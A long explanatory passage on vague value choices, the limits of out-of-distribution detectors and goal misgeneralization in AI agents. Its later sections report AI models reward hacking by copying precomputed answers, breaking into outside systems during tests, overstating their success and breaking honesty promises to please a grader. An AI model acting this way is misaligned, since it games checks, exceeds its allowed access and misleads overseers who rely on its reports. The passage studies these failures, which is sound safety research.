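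Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, uses this account to explain why such choices remain uncomfortable. A friend in your position could have used the same method and reached the opposite judgement, and you would then have to say that she was wrong. So you have to admit that your own method is unreliable. He also agrees with Dougherty that learning no answer exists shouldn't remove your anxiety. It makes sense to avoid these judgement calls when you can. If Alpha can pay for a holiday either with his own work before he enters the Cabinet or with Omega's work afterwards, he should do the work himself, because that is definitely fair, whereas the other deal is fair only if he is Omega.

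All of this assumes that we can reasonably care about borderline matters for their own sake. The philosopher Andrew Bacon denies this. If he is right, a rational person must give the same value to any two outcomes that match in every precise detail, so a borderline condition could never make the difference between a value of 1 and a value of 0. *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* disagrees, arguing that it is rational to care about truth even when it is vague, though the same may not be true of pain. Spencer (2022) makes the same claim about permissibility. This view seems right in Mary's case, because if you care about keeping your promises, you won't stop caring when you learn that you may have made a borderline one.

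### Permissible steps to a bad result

Being free to choose either way can leave Alpha worse off when one choice follows another. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers to return half the money if he cancels the contract. If Alpha is Omega, keeping the contract is worth +100 and cancelling only +5. If he isn't, keeping it is worth −100 and cancelling −95. Cancelling is best on the second sharpening, so Caprice permits it. But if Alpha cancels, he loses $50 for nothing and ends up five points worse off than if he had refused to invest at the start, whether or not he is Omega.

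You might swap apple pie with cream for lemon sorbet, since neither is better, and then swap the sorbet for plain apple pie. Each swap seems permissible, but together they leave you with the same pie without the cream. The philosopher Adam Elga raised this kind of problem as an objection to theories that permit imprecise beliefs, and Chang noticed the same problem with options on a par.

Weatherson answers by judging whole sequences of choices. A sequence is permissible only if some single sharpening makes all of it best, and no sharpening does that for investing and then cancelling. However, Williams points out that nobody can decide in advance how to respond to every offer they might receive.

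Williams therefore applies the idea one step at a time. Once Alpha invests, Williams rules out the sharpenings on which investing was a mistake, and on those that remain, Alpha should keep the contract. Elga objects that this would change Alpha's beliefs without any new evidence. Williams has two replies. Alpha could leave his beliefs alone and keep a record of the sharpenings his actions have ruled out. Or he could make up his mind, reasoning that he acts rationally, that he invested, and that he must therefore be Omega. The second reply seems to have Alpha decide that something is true because he has already bet on it. The first protects him from the broker just as well and assumes much less.

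Sarah Moss responds that what it is rational for Alpha to do depends on which precise view he identifies with when he acts. She compares acting on imprecise beliefs to facing a moral dilemma, where a person who is torn may come to identify with one side. If Alpha genuinely changes his mind after investing, cancelling can be reasonable even though it costs him money. We usually judge people this way. Someone who leaves law school after a year has wasted the fees, but she may have been reasonable both to start and to leave. The drawback is that a broker could still take Alpha's money by persuading him to change his mind.

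Elga also put a second puzzle to Williams. Suppose the broker offers to pay Alpha a few extra dollars, worth one point, to decide five minutes later. If Alpha expects to choose at random then, waiting is worth 56 points if he is Omega (the average of 100 and 10, plus 1) and −94 if he isn't. Investing now is better in the first case and refusing now is better in the second, so Caprice would forbid him to wait, even though the extra dollars are free money. Williams replies that Alpha should expect his later self to choose rationally. Waiting is then worth 101 on the sharpenings where he is Omega, because he will invest, and −89 on the others, because he will refuse. This makes waiting the best option on every sharpening.

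This reply wouldn't help if the broker paid Alpha to let a coin decide. Tossing a coin involves no judgement, so the values stay at 56 and −94, and Caprice forbids the toss. The toss also wouldn't commit Alpha to either answer, so he could still fall for the offer to cancel. Williams finds this preference for deciding oneself "both intriguing and puzzling".

### What an adviser can do

You might ask someone else for help with your vote. If you have forgotten what you said to Mary, a friend who was standing next to you can tell you, and a second witness can check her story. But if you remember every word and it is borderline whether they amounted to a promise, your friend has no answer to report. She can either make the judgement call for you, by telling you to treat them as a promise, or tell you that you are free to make it yourself.

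The difference also affects what you should do with a second opinion. If two witnesses contradict each other about what you said, at least one is wrong, so it makes sense to keep asking. But two advisers can reach opposite judgements about a borderline promise without either having missed anything. If you follow one adviser today and the other tomorrow, you can end up like Alpha after he cancels his contract. Compromising between them can also be a mistake, if Caprice is right about the cheap treatment. It would be safer to choose one adviser, write down what she decides and apply it to similar cases.

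An adviser also has to think about what you will do next. Williams notes that the same step can be part of both an excellent plan and a dreadful one, so even an ideal adviser shouldn't just tell you to take it unless she has some assurance about your later choices. If a friend tells Alpha to invest, she should also tell him not to cancel.

Anyone who overheard the conversation can report what you said, but not everyone has the authority to decide what you now owe Mary. Mary may be the best person to ask. In a borderline case, she can't tell you whether you promised, but she can release you from any promise you made.

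## Why do detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss contested choices?

Before a system can ask Mary or anyone else, something has to make it stop. Engineers already have tools that stop a system at unfamiliar inputs. These tools, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, look for inputs that come from a different source or process than the training examples. A detector scores how likely each input is to be OOD, and the system stops when the score crosses a threshold. Common detectors compute the score from a classifier's confidence, the input's distance to the training examples, or an estimate of how densely those examples lie around it.

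### Confidence

Suppose a shop trains a classifier to sort customers' messages into refunds, deliveries and complaints. The classifier gives each label a raw number *z*, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(label) = exp(*z* for that label) ÷ (sum of exp(*z*) over all labels)

The detector takes the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and flags the message if the MSP is below a threshold, such as 0.6. Raw numbers of 5, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.975, 0.018 and 0.007, so the detector doesn't flag the message. Raw numbers of 1, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the detector flags it.

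The flagged message might be in a language that the classifier has never processed, or it might be an ordinary message that fits two labels equally well, such as a refund request for a late parcel. MSP can't distinguish these cases, because it measures only how uncertain the classifier is about which label to give.

### Distance

Before a neural network picks a label, it turns the input into a list of numbers called features. Engineers can record the average features μ of the training examples with a given label, and a matrix *S* that describes how the features vary around that average. The Mahalanobis distance *D* of a new input with features *f* is then given by:

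*D*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

The detector computes this for every label and keeps the smallest result. The matrix *S*⁻¹ scales each difference relative to normal variation. For example, suppose two unrelated features both average 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input at (3, 0) has a distance of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, and an input at (0, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3. The second input is more unusual, even though it is closer to the average in ordinary distance. The score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training inputs.

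### Density

A density model estimates how tightly the training examples cluster around each possible input, and the detector flags inputs where the density is low. However, the model can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give an example in which the training data are numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new data come from a narrower curve with the same mean. If the new standard deviation is σ, the average log density of the new numbers is −½ log(2π) − σ²/2. This is −1.42 for numbers like the training data (σ = 1) and −0.92 for new numbers with σ = 0.1. The new numbers get the higher density because they all lie near 0, where the training curve peaks.

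The same thing happens with images. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher densities to photos of house numbers than to other photos from CIFAR-10.

Density measures how tightly the training data cluster around an input. Zhang and Wischik recommend a likelihood ratio for finding out whether the input came from a different source. The ratio divides the input's density under the new source by its density under the training source. If 5% of inputs come from the new source and the ratio for this one is 10, the probability that it is new is about 34%. However, calculating the ratio requires first specifying what inputs from the new source look like, which nobody can do for a truly unforeseen input.

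### Ambiguous photos and confident mistakes

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC. This is the probability that the detector gives an out-of-distribution input a more suspicious score than a familiar one (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023, *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*). A detector that scores inputs at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

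Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors fail because they measure something other than whether an input comes from a different source. Many of their experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Some photos show several objects, so more than one label is right. Classifiers are unsure about these photos, even though they come from the same collection as the rest. When Li and colleagues used confidence to separate them from out-of-distribution photos, the AUROC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

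Many OOD images also pass as familiar. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three collections of OOD images, using the usual threshold, which lets 95% of familiar images pass. On average, 66.5% of the OOD images also passed when the score was MSP, and over 60% passed with three other confidence scores. Even with the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, between 45% and 56% passed with MSP. Detection was no easier with text. With a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, at least 95% of the sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions passed.

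Distance scores fail for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise planes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them almost the same features.

A better distance formula can't fix this. Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the features of both familiar and OOD images, an advantage a real detector never has. The classifier still could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. They also found most features irrelevant to any given detection task. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the features that helped with one OOD collection made detection worse on others.

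Reward models probably learn little about whether a question is disputed, because that information does little to help them predict which answer annotators will prefer. A reward model built from a language model may still retain some information about the dispute from its earlier training, but a distance computed over all its features would mix that information with thousands of irrelevant differences.

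### Attempts to repair the detectors

Outlier exposure, a popular fix, trains the classifier to give every label the same probability on a set of out-of-distribution examples. This improved detection on most of the datasets Li and colleagues tried, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered classification accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar kinds of object, such as blurred or noisy ones.

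Another possible fix is to add a label for "none of these". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice. A "contested" label taught with examples about abortion and assisted suicide might have the same problem, working for similar questions but failing on a family's quarrel over a will.

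Ensembles, which are several models trained for the same task, are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data would remove. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, but OOD inputs don't go away. When they tested another method of estimating epistemic uncertainty on a classifier of planes, dogs and trucks, it got worse at detecting OOD inputs as the training set grew. The objection applies even more strongly to contested choices, because the oldest disputes tend to have the most data.

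Larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but still not good enough. Across 54 models, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally detected unfamiliar inputs better, though some of the best results came from models whose earlier training had included the supposedly new kinds of object. Even the largest model that Li and colleagues examined had an error of over 5% that no method based on its features could remove.

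Better density models don't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model fit its training data less well, its detection improved steadily. A diffusion model they tested, a modern type of image generator, detected photos of wildlife reasonably well but failed badly on photos of textures. Combining confidence with distance helped on some collections but not others.

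### What a perfect detector would miss

A detector that overcame all these problems would always identify inputs from a new source. It would flag the new alloy for the bridge bolt and the simulated copy of a dead person, but pass the familiar question of what to tell a dying patient. That would be correct for an OOD detector, because it is designed to detect whether an input is new, not whether human values settle the question.

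Researchers who study OOD detection distinguish two kinds of shift. A covariate shift changes how an input looks but preserves its label, as when a photo of a cat becomes a cartoon of a cat. A semantic shift introduces an input that none of the labels fit, such as a photo of a plane given to a classifier of cats and dogs. Similarly, a change to a choice may or may not change the right answer, and how new the choice looks is a poor guide to whether it has.

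| Change to a familiar case | How new does it look? | What happens to the right choice? |
|---|---|---|
| The returned kettle is a model launched last week | Slightly | It stays the same |
| The bridge bolt is made of a new alloy | Very | It stays the same: use the bolt if it passes the tests |
| The dying patient's notes now include the line "I want to know everything" | Hardly at all | A contested choice becomes much closer to settled |
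| A family's saved messages from a dead relative go into a program that replies in her voice | Very | A settled choice, keeping the messages, becomes a contested one |

A perfect novelty detector would treat the alloy and the talking program alike. It might also miss the line in the patient's notes, which changes the right choice more than the alloy does. Making the detector more sensitive would not help, because it would then flag every other new line in the notes too.

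Improving an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can make it worse at finding contested choices. When a classifier is unsure about a familiar photo because several labels are correct, the detector may flag the photo. An OOD researcher counts that flag as a false alarm and tries to remove it. Someone looking for value ambiguity would want to keep it, because it marks an input with no single right answer.

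This suggests using low confidence as a sign of dispute rather than of novelty, which could work if the training data preserved the disagreement. The Jeddah patients split 51 to 43 on withholding a diagnosis, so a classifier trained on all their answers would be about 54% confident in the majority view, low enough to be flagged. But if developers reduced those answers to one label, as they usually do, training would push the confidence towards 100%. Even when the data preserves the disagreement, a low score could still mean that the input is unfamiliar.

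### What counts as new depends on the features

Every input is new in some respect. When a customer returns a kettle, for example, its serial number is unique and the customer has never returned that kettle before. A detector is useful only if it ignores most such differences, and somebody has to decide which ones to ignore.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learned the frequency of every breed would rate any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat. If the purpose is to spot things that aren't pets, the model should ignore breed and learn only how common dogs and cats are. Li and colleagues conclude that the user has to define what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), and that even a user with a definition in mind can find it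 hard to specify.

Whether a detector works can also depend on the choice of features. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, studied reward hacking, in which a language model learns to get high scores for bad answers by exploiting flaws in a reward model. They built a reward model that discards details irrelevant to human preferences. Hacked answers had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones in this model's features. They did not find this pattern in a standard reward model.

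A designer might therefore use only morally relevant features, so that a choice counts as new only if it differs from earlier ones in a way that matters, but people often disagree about which differences matter. For example, families have long kept letters and recordings from dead relatives. A program that replies in a dead woman's voice is a new kind of thing if it matters that the program replies, and only a better recording if it doesn't. Choosing the right features for this case would already require settling much of the dispute. Even with well-chosen features, the dying patient's case would still look familiar, because its morally relevant features have appeared in earlier cases.

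### When novelty is a useful warning

Novelty detectors are still useful, because unfamiliar inputs often cause mistakes that have nothing to do with disputed values. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model that summarises news articles and receives a cooking recipe. With a detector, the system could tell the user that it can't produce an output instead of producing a bad one.

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks step by step, have similar trouble. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested seven language models on tasks in a computer terminal. Each test started from a successful solution and changed one condition that the solution relied on, without telling the agent. The goal stayed the same and the task was still possible. Observing the change did not by itself determine whether an agent recovered, so a warning might not have been enough. But a warning would have been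 appropriate, because the agent's method had stopped working and nobody disputed its goal.

Detectors are good at spotting large changes in behaviour. *DUO* (2026) applied one to records of simulated agents' actions. The detector distinguished random behaviour from familiar behaviour almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.997 and 1.000, but it was close to chance when the new records came from agents of medium skill and resembled part of the familiar data.

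Novelty is also a reason to distrust a reward model's score. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that a test on held-out data from the same source measures only whether a model has learned that source's preferences. The scores may not carry over to other prompts and styles of answer. One proposed safeguard is to use an ensemble of reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains them on different parts of the data or from different random starting points, and measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of their scores. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) found that predictions with low uncertainty were more reliable than those with high uncertainty, so discarding uncertain scores can help.

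Miao and colleagues go further and subtract a penalty for an answer's distance from the training data. If a reward model gives an answer the score *r*, training uses *r* − γ*D*, where *D* is the distance and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose γ is 0.3. An ordinary answer with a score of 5 and a distance of 1 gets 4.7, while a strange answer with a score of 7 and a distance of 12 gets 3.4, so the language model learns to prefer the ordinary answer. This is sensible because a high score far from the data is more likely to be a mistake. But the penalty does not discourage an answer that takes one side of an old dispute if the training data contain many answers like it.

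Uncertainty estimates can fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates its estimates on examples from the training distribution and acknowledges that they may become less reliable if the inputs shift severely. Some researchers try to separate unfamiliarity from disagreement. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), for instance, treats inconsistent labels and out-of-distribution inputs as different sources of uncertainty.

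### Can novelty reveal harmful requests?

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) defend the use of novelty in *Trust The Typical*. They argue that a safety filter should learn what safe requests look like and flag everything else, since nobody can list every possible attack. They trained their filter on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. When set to catch 95% of the offensive prompts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive text, it wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts, compared with 75% for the best specialised filter they compared it with.

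However, the safe prompts were mostly instructions to an AI assistant, and they came from different datasets than the harmful text, so the filter may have done well partly by recognising the type of text. It did much worse on XSTest, where harmful prompts closely resemble harmless ones. Its AUROC there was between 0.58 and 0.68, depending on the version.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, took both familiar and unfamiliar examples from one collection, Civil Comments, so that a detector could rely less on differences in the type of text. Non-toxic comments were the familiar examples, and toxic comments of similar length were the unfamiliar ones. A distance score got an AUROC of 0.467, which means it tended to rate the toxic comments as slightly less unusual than the non-toxic ones. Ganguly and colleagues had reported an AUROC of up to 0.97 on Civil Comments, but their familiar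 examples were safe prompts from other sources. The two studies also used different features and models, so the source of the familiar examples may explain only part of the gap.

Saghir found a similar reversal with hate speech, where the distance score got 0.444. A classifier trained on labelled examples got 0.644 from the same features, so they did contain useful information. The hateful messages formed a tight cluster whose centre was further from the familiar average than the centre of the ordinary messages, but the ordinary messages were so spread out that many lay further away still. This resembles Zhang and Wischik's narrow bell curve. But the same score did rank spam and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards in the right direction. Differences in message length can also make a detector look better than it is. Another score fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam once Saghir compared messages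 of similar length.

Harmful text isn't the same as a contested choice, because most people would agree about much of it. But if a novelty detector can miss hate speech when the ordinary messages come from the same source, it is unlikely to pick out one disputed decision among many routine ones in the same hospital.

### How much caution can buy

A cautious designer might accept all these weaknesses and flag unfamiliar choices anyway. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that misses and false alarms may not be equally harmful, and a missed value question could be much worse than an unnecessary interruption. In the earlier example of 10,000 choices, flagging the 500 unfamiliar ones caught 40 contested choices and raised 460 false alarms, or 11.5 false alarms per contested choice caught. Flagging is worthwhile if catching a contested choice matters more than avoiding 11.5 needless questions.

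A detector of unfamiliar inputs misses the 260 contested choices that are familiar. The designer could lower the threshold until the system flags familiar choices too. But if the contested ones look no newer than the settled ones, catching 95% of the 260 means flagging about 95% of all 9,500 familiar choices. People would have to answer another 9,025 questions, of which 247 would be about contested choices. Picking familiar choices at random would work just as well.

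## Why does a system that has learned the wrong goal raise no alarm?

A system can also choose badly on a question nobody disputes, because training left it with the wrong goal. Experiments with a simple video game suggest that such a system may not signal any uncertainty when its goal leads it away from what its designers wanted, or may do so only after it has made the mistake.

### The coin at the end of the level

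*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and the only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, beside a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

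Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from ordinary failure because the system remains competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside a partner that always took the right route. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down. When they instead gave it a partner that took a wrong route, it skilfully kept following that partner despite repeated penalties, which it received as part of its input.

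The designers had specified the reward correctly in both cases. In CoinRun, running right and fetching the coin earned the same points throughout training, so neither goal had an advantage in score. Running right seems to have been easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

These were small networks that learned only from the screen, and the work dates from 2021 and 2022. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain the problem.

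The CoinRun agent had one part that chose moves and another, the "critic", that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic might have registered the loss. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also tried levels where the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different goals, and neither goal was the coin.

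### An expert to ask

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests a CoinRun agent that could ask an expert for help. The researchers trained the agent with the coin always at the far right, and the expert with the coin in random places. The agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the move for that step.

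They tried five measures of doubt, all taken from the agent's scores for its possible moves:

- the probability of the likeliest move
- the probability of the move it picked
- the highest raw score behind those probabilities
- the raw score of the move it picked
- the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over many moves

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using levels from training. For example, the agent might ask whenever its top probability was lower than in 80% of training steps. They compared the measures at equal rates of asking, so no measure could do better just because the agent asked more often.

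All five measures helped the agent collect more coins than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have realised at the wall that there was no coin. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent was uncertain because standing there with the level still running was unfamiliar, not because it noticed that it had missed something. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall.

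The researchers next tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD. It learns to pack the training inputs into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. It barely beat the five measures when run on the raw screen, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did clearly better when run on the agent's own features.

Neither version beat asking at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step collected significantly more coins than one using any of the five measures, and about as many as one using the detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because many came early, while the expert could still steer towards the coin. The detector that used the agent's features also spread its requests over the whole level, and the researchers found no link between those requests and the coin's appearance. Its advantage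 over the five measures may therefore have come from the timing of its requests.

### Doubt about a difference the agent never learned

Trinh and colleagues tested whether a system could choose better when to ask for help. They trained two comparison policies directly on the test levels with the expert available, an advantage no real developer would have. Both policies learned when to let the expert take over, and they collected far more coins than any other method.

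The policy that received the raw screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second policy had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. That strategy works well for a policy that can't detect coins, which suggests that the agent's features contained no information about the coin.

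The evidence for this is indirect, because a policy can fail to find information that is there. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it would have, so their network may have kept some weak information about the coin. But information that weak would be of little use for deciding when to ask.

The mechanism is general. If *f*(*x*) stands for the features of an input *x*, any measure of doubt *u* that uses only those features, or the action probabilities computed from them, can be written as:

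doubt = *u*(*f*(*x*))

If a screen with a coin on a ledge and the same screen without the coin produce the same features, they also produce the same doubt, whichever measure we choose for *u*. Suppose the agent gives "run right" a probability of 0.97 on both screens and asks when that probability is below a threshold. It will ask on neither screen if the threshold is 0.95 and on both if it is 0.98, so no threshold makes it ask only when there is a coin. A detector that reads the raw screen avoids this problem, but it has to distinguish the coin from all the other differences between screens.

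The same thing could happen with values. A hospital might train an assistant on cases in which patients and their families always wanted the same thing, and the assistant might learn to do what the family asks. It might then be given the case of a patient whose notes include the line "I want to know everything" but whose family has asked for the diagnosis to be withheld. If the assistant never learned to treat the patient's wishes as separate from the family's, it would withhold the diagnosis without any sign of doubt. To notice the conflict, it would have to consider both possible goals, doing what the patient wants and doing what the family wants.

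### Nineteen more environments

One game is a narrow basis for a general claim. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test, YRC-Bench, with 19 environments that include grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. In each one, a novice agent that has mastered its training tasks faces altered versions of them, and a rule decides at every step whether the novice or an expert acts. Each step the expert takes incurs a fixed penalty.

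Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods of finding such a rule and tested more than 2,600 rules. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Measures based on the novice's action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Deep SVDD did better in CoinRun, so neither ranking is a safe guide to a new task.

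The result about features held up better. Danesh and colleagues also trained rules directly on the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, rules that received the raw observations did better than those limited to the novice's features or action probabilities. An agent that has only practised working alone apparently doesn't develop much usable information about when it needs help.

The benchmark simplifies the problem by using programs rather than people as experts and giving every question the same penalty. To tune a rule without using the test tasks, the researchers put a deliberately weakened copy of the novice in the novice's role and the ordinary novice in the expert's. This requires knowing roughly how badly the novice will do after the change, and they left out environments where they couldn't make a suitable weak copy. The CoinRun levels in the benchmark also differ in difficulty,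 so a novice there may fail through lack of skill, which makes the results weaker evidence about agents that have the skill but the wrong goal.

### Training on the levels that expose the wrong goal

Another approach is to prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner scores about 0.999 on average, while a mouse that looks for the cheese scores 1. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so it only slightly favours the second mouse.

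Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a different target, which is to minimize the agent's highest regret in any level. Regret is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's expected score. The mouse that runs to the corner has no regret in 999 mazes and a regret of 1 in the remaining maze. During training, an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest, so it keeps choosing that maze until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

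They prove two theorems about this. A level is *telling* if pursuing the wrong goal there can lower the agent's score by more than *C* points, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of telling levels in training, β their share after deployment, and ε how far below the best possible result training may stop.

- If α ≤ ε, ordinary training can accept an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly and, once deployed, falls more than β*C* short of the best possible score.
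- An agent within ε of the minimax-regret optimum falls at most ε short, however the mix of levels changes.

For instance, if α and ε are both 0.001, β is 0.9 and *C* is 0.5, the first agent can fall more than 0.45 short, while the second can fall at most 0.001 short. The first theorem shows only that ordinary training can go wrong.

In experiments with three maze games, ordinary training needed about 10% telling levels to learn the right goal in two of them and about 1% in the third. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The best method succeeded in all three games with as few as one telling level in 100,000, but it relied on an algorithm that calculated the exact best score for each maze. When the same adversary estimated that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys to open chests,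 because high scores were rare in the telling levels and the estimates were poor.

The method doesn't require anyone to know the wrong goal in advance, but it assumes that training can reach the levels that reveal it and that the reward is reliable there. The second assumption holds in the cheese task but fails for contested choices. The patients in Jeddah disagreed about withholding a diagnosis, so there is no agreed best score from which to calculate regret. If a developer picked one side's answer as the reward, minimax-regret training would make the system pursue that answer more reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in those cases.

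### Do language models behave like the CoinRun agent?

Language models learn from huge amounts of text before they practise any task, so they represent many distinctions that their tasks never required. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal square. Some grids also contained a useless key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a separate analysis, the researchers could recover the goal's approximate location from the model's internal activity, so the model sometimes moved towards the wrong object even though it could represent the right one.

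A model can even identify its own behaviour as unwanted and carry on. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to write a fast program, instead copied the answer the scoring system had already calculated. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all 10 times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating did.

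A newer model behaved similarly in a more serious case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. When Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. In some of the incidents, though, the models tried to stop the task.

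These cases are more hopeful than CoinRun in one respect, because a monitor could sometimes detect the problem by reading the model's reasoning or asking about its plan. The tasks on which o3 defended its cheating are closer to CoinRun, because asking the model would have raised no alarm.

Language agents can also learn the wrong behaviour in a similar way. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, point out that a model can predict a recorded action either by checking the task or by continuing the usual sequence of steps. Both fit the training data, just as running right and fetching the coin did. The researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81% of its responses in a simulated household, 37% in a science simulation and 95% in an online shop. In the household,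 it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next step, and 28.9% when it didn't.

Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on complete tasks and then changed the task. As training went on, the models more often repeated the old action even though it no longer suited the task. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

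Measures of doubt can fail in language models for other reasons. Arghal and colleagues found that once a model has finished reasoning, the probability of its chosen action approaches 1, so that number is a poor guide to its uncertainty. Asking for an estimate in words has problems too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models judge whether finished repairs to software would work:

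| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Confidence often fell during the work, but by about as much for successful repairs as for failed ones. Labs have since released stronger models, and these failures show a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives an example closer to goal misgeneralization. An agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the job properly. Faulty code produced error messages, but breaches of company policy often did not, and the agent considered a task finished once its code ran.

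Some wrong goals may also survive more varied training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies on invented documents about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores the model. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

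A model that aims to please the grader scores as well as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Adding more levels won't separate the two unless the grader makes a mistake in some of them, and in those levels training would favour the model that aims to please the grader. Minimax-regret training has the same weakness if the grader's score defines regret, because a model that always pleases the grader has no regret.

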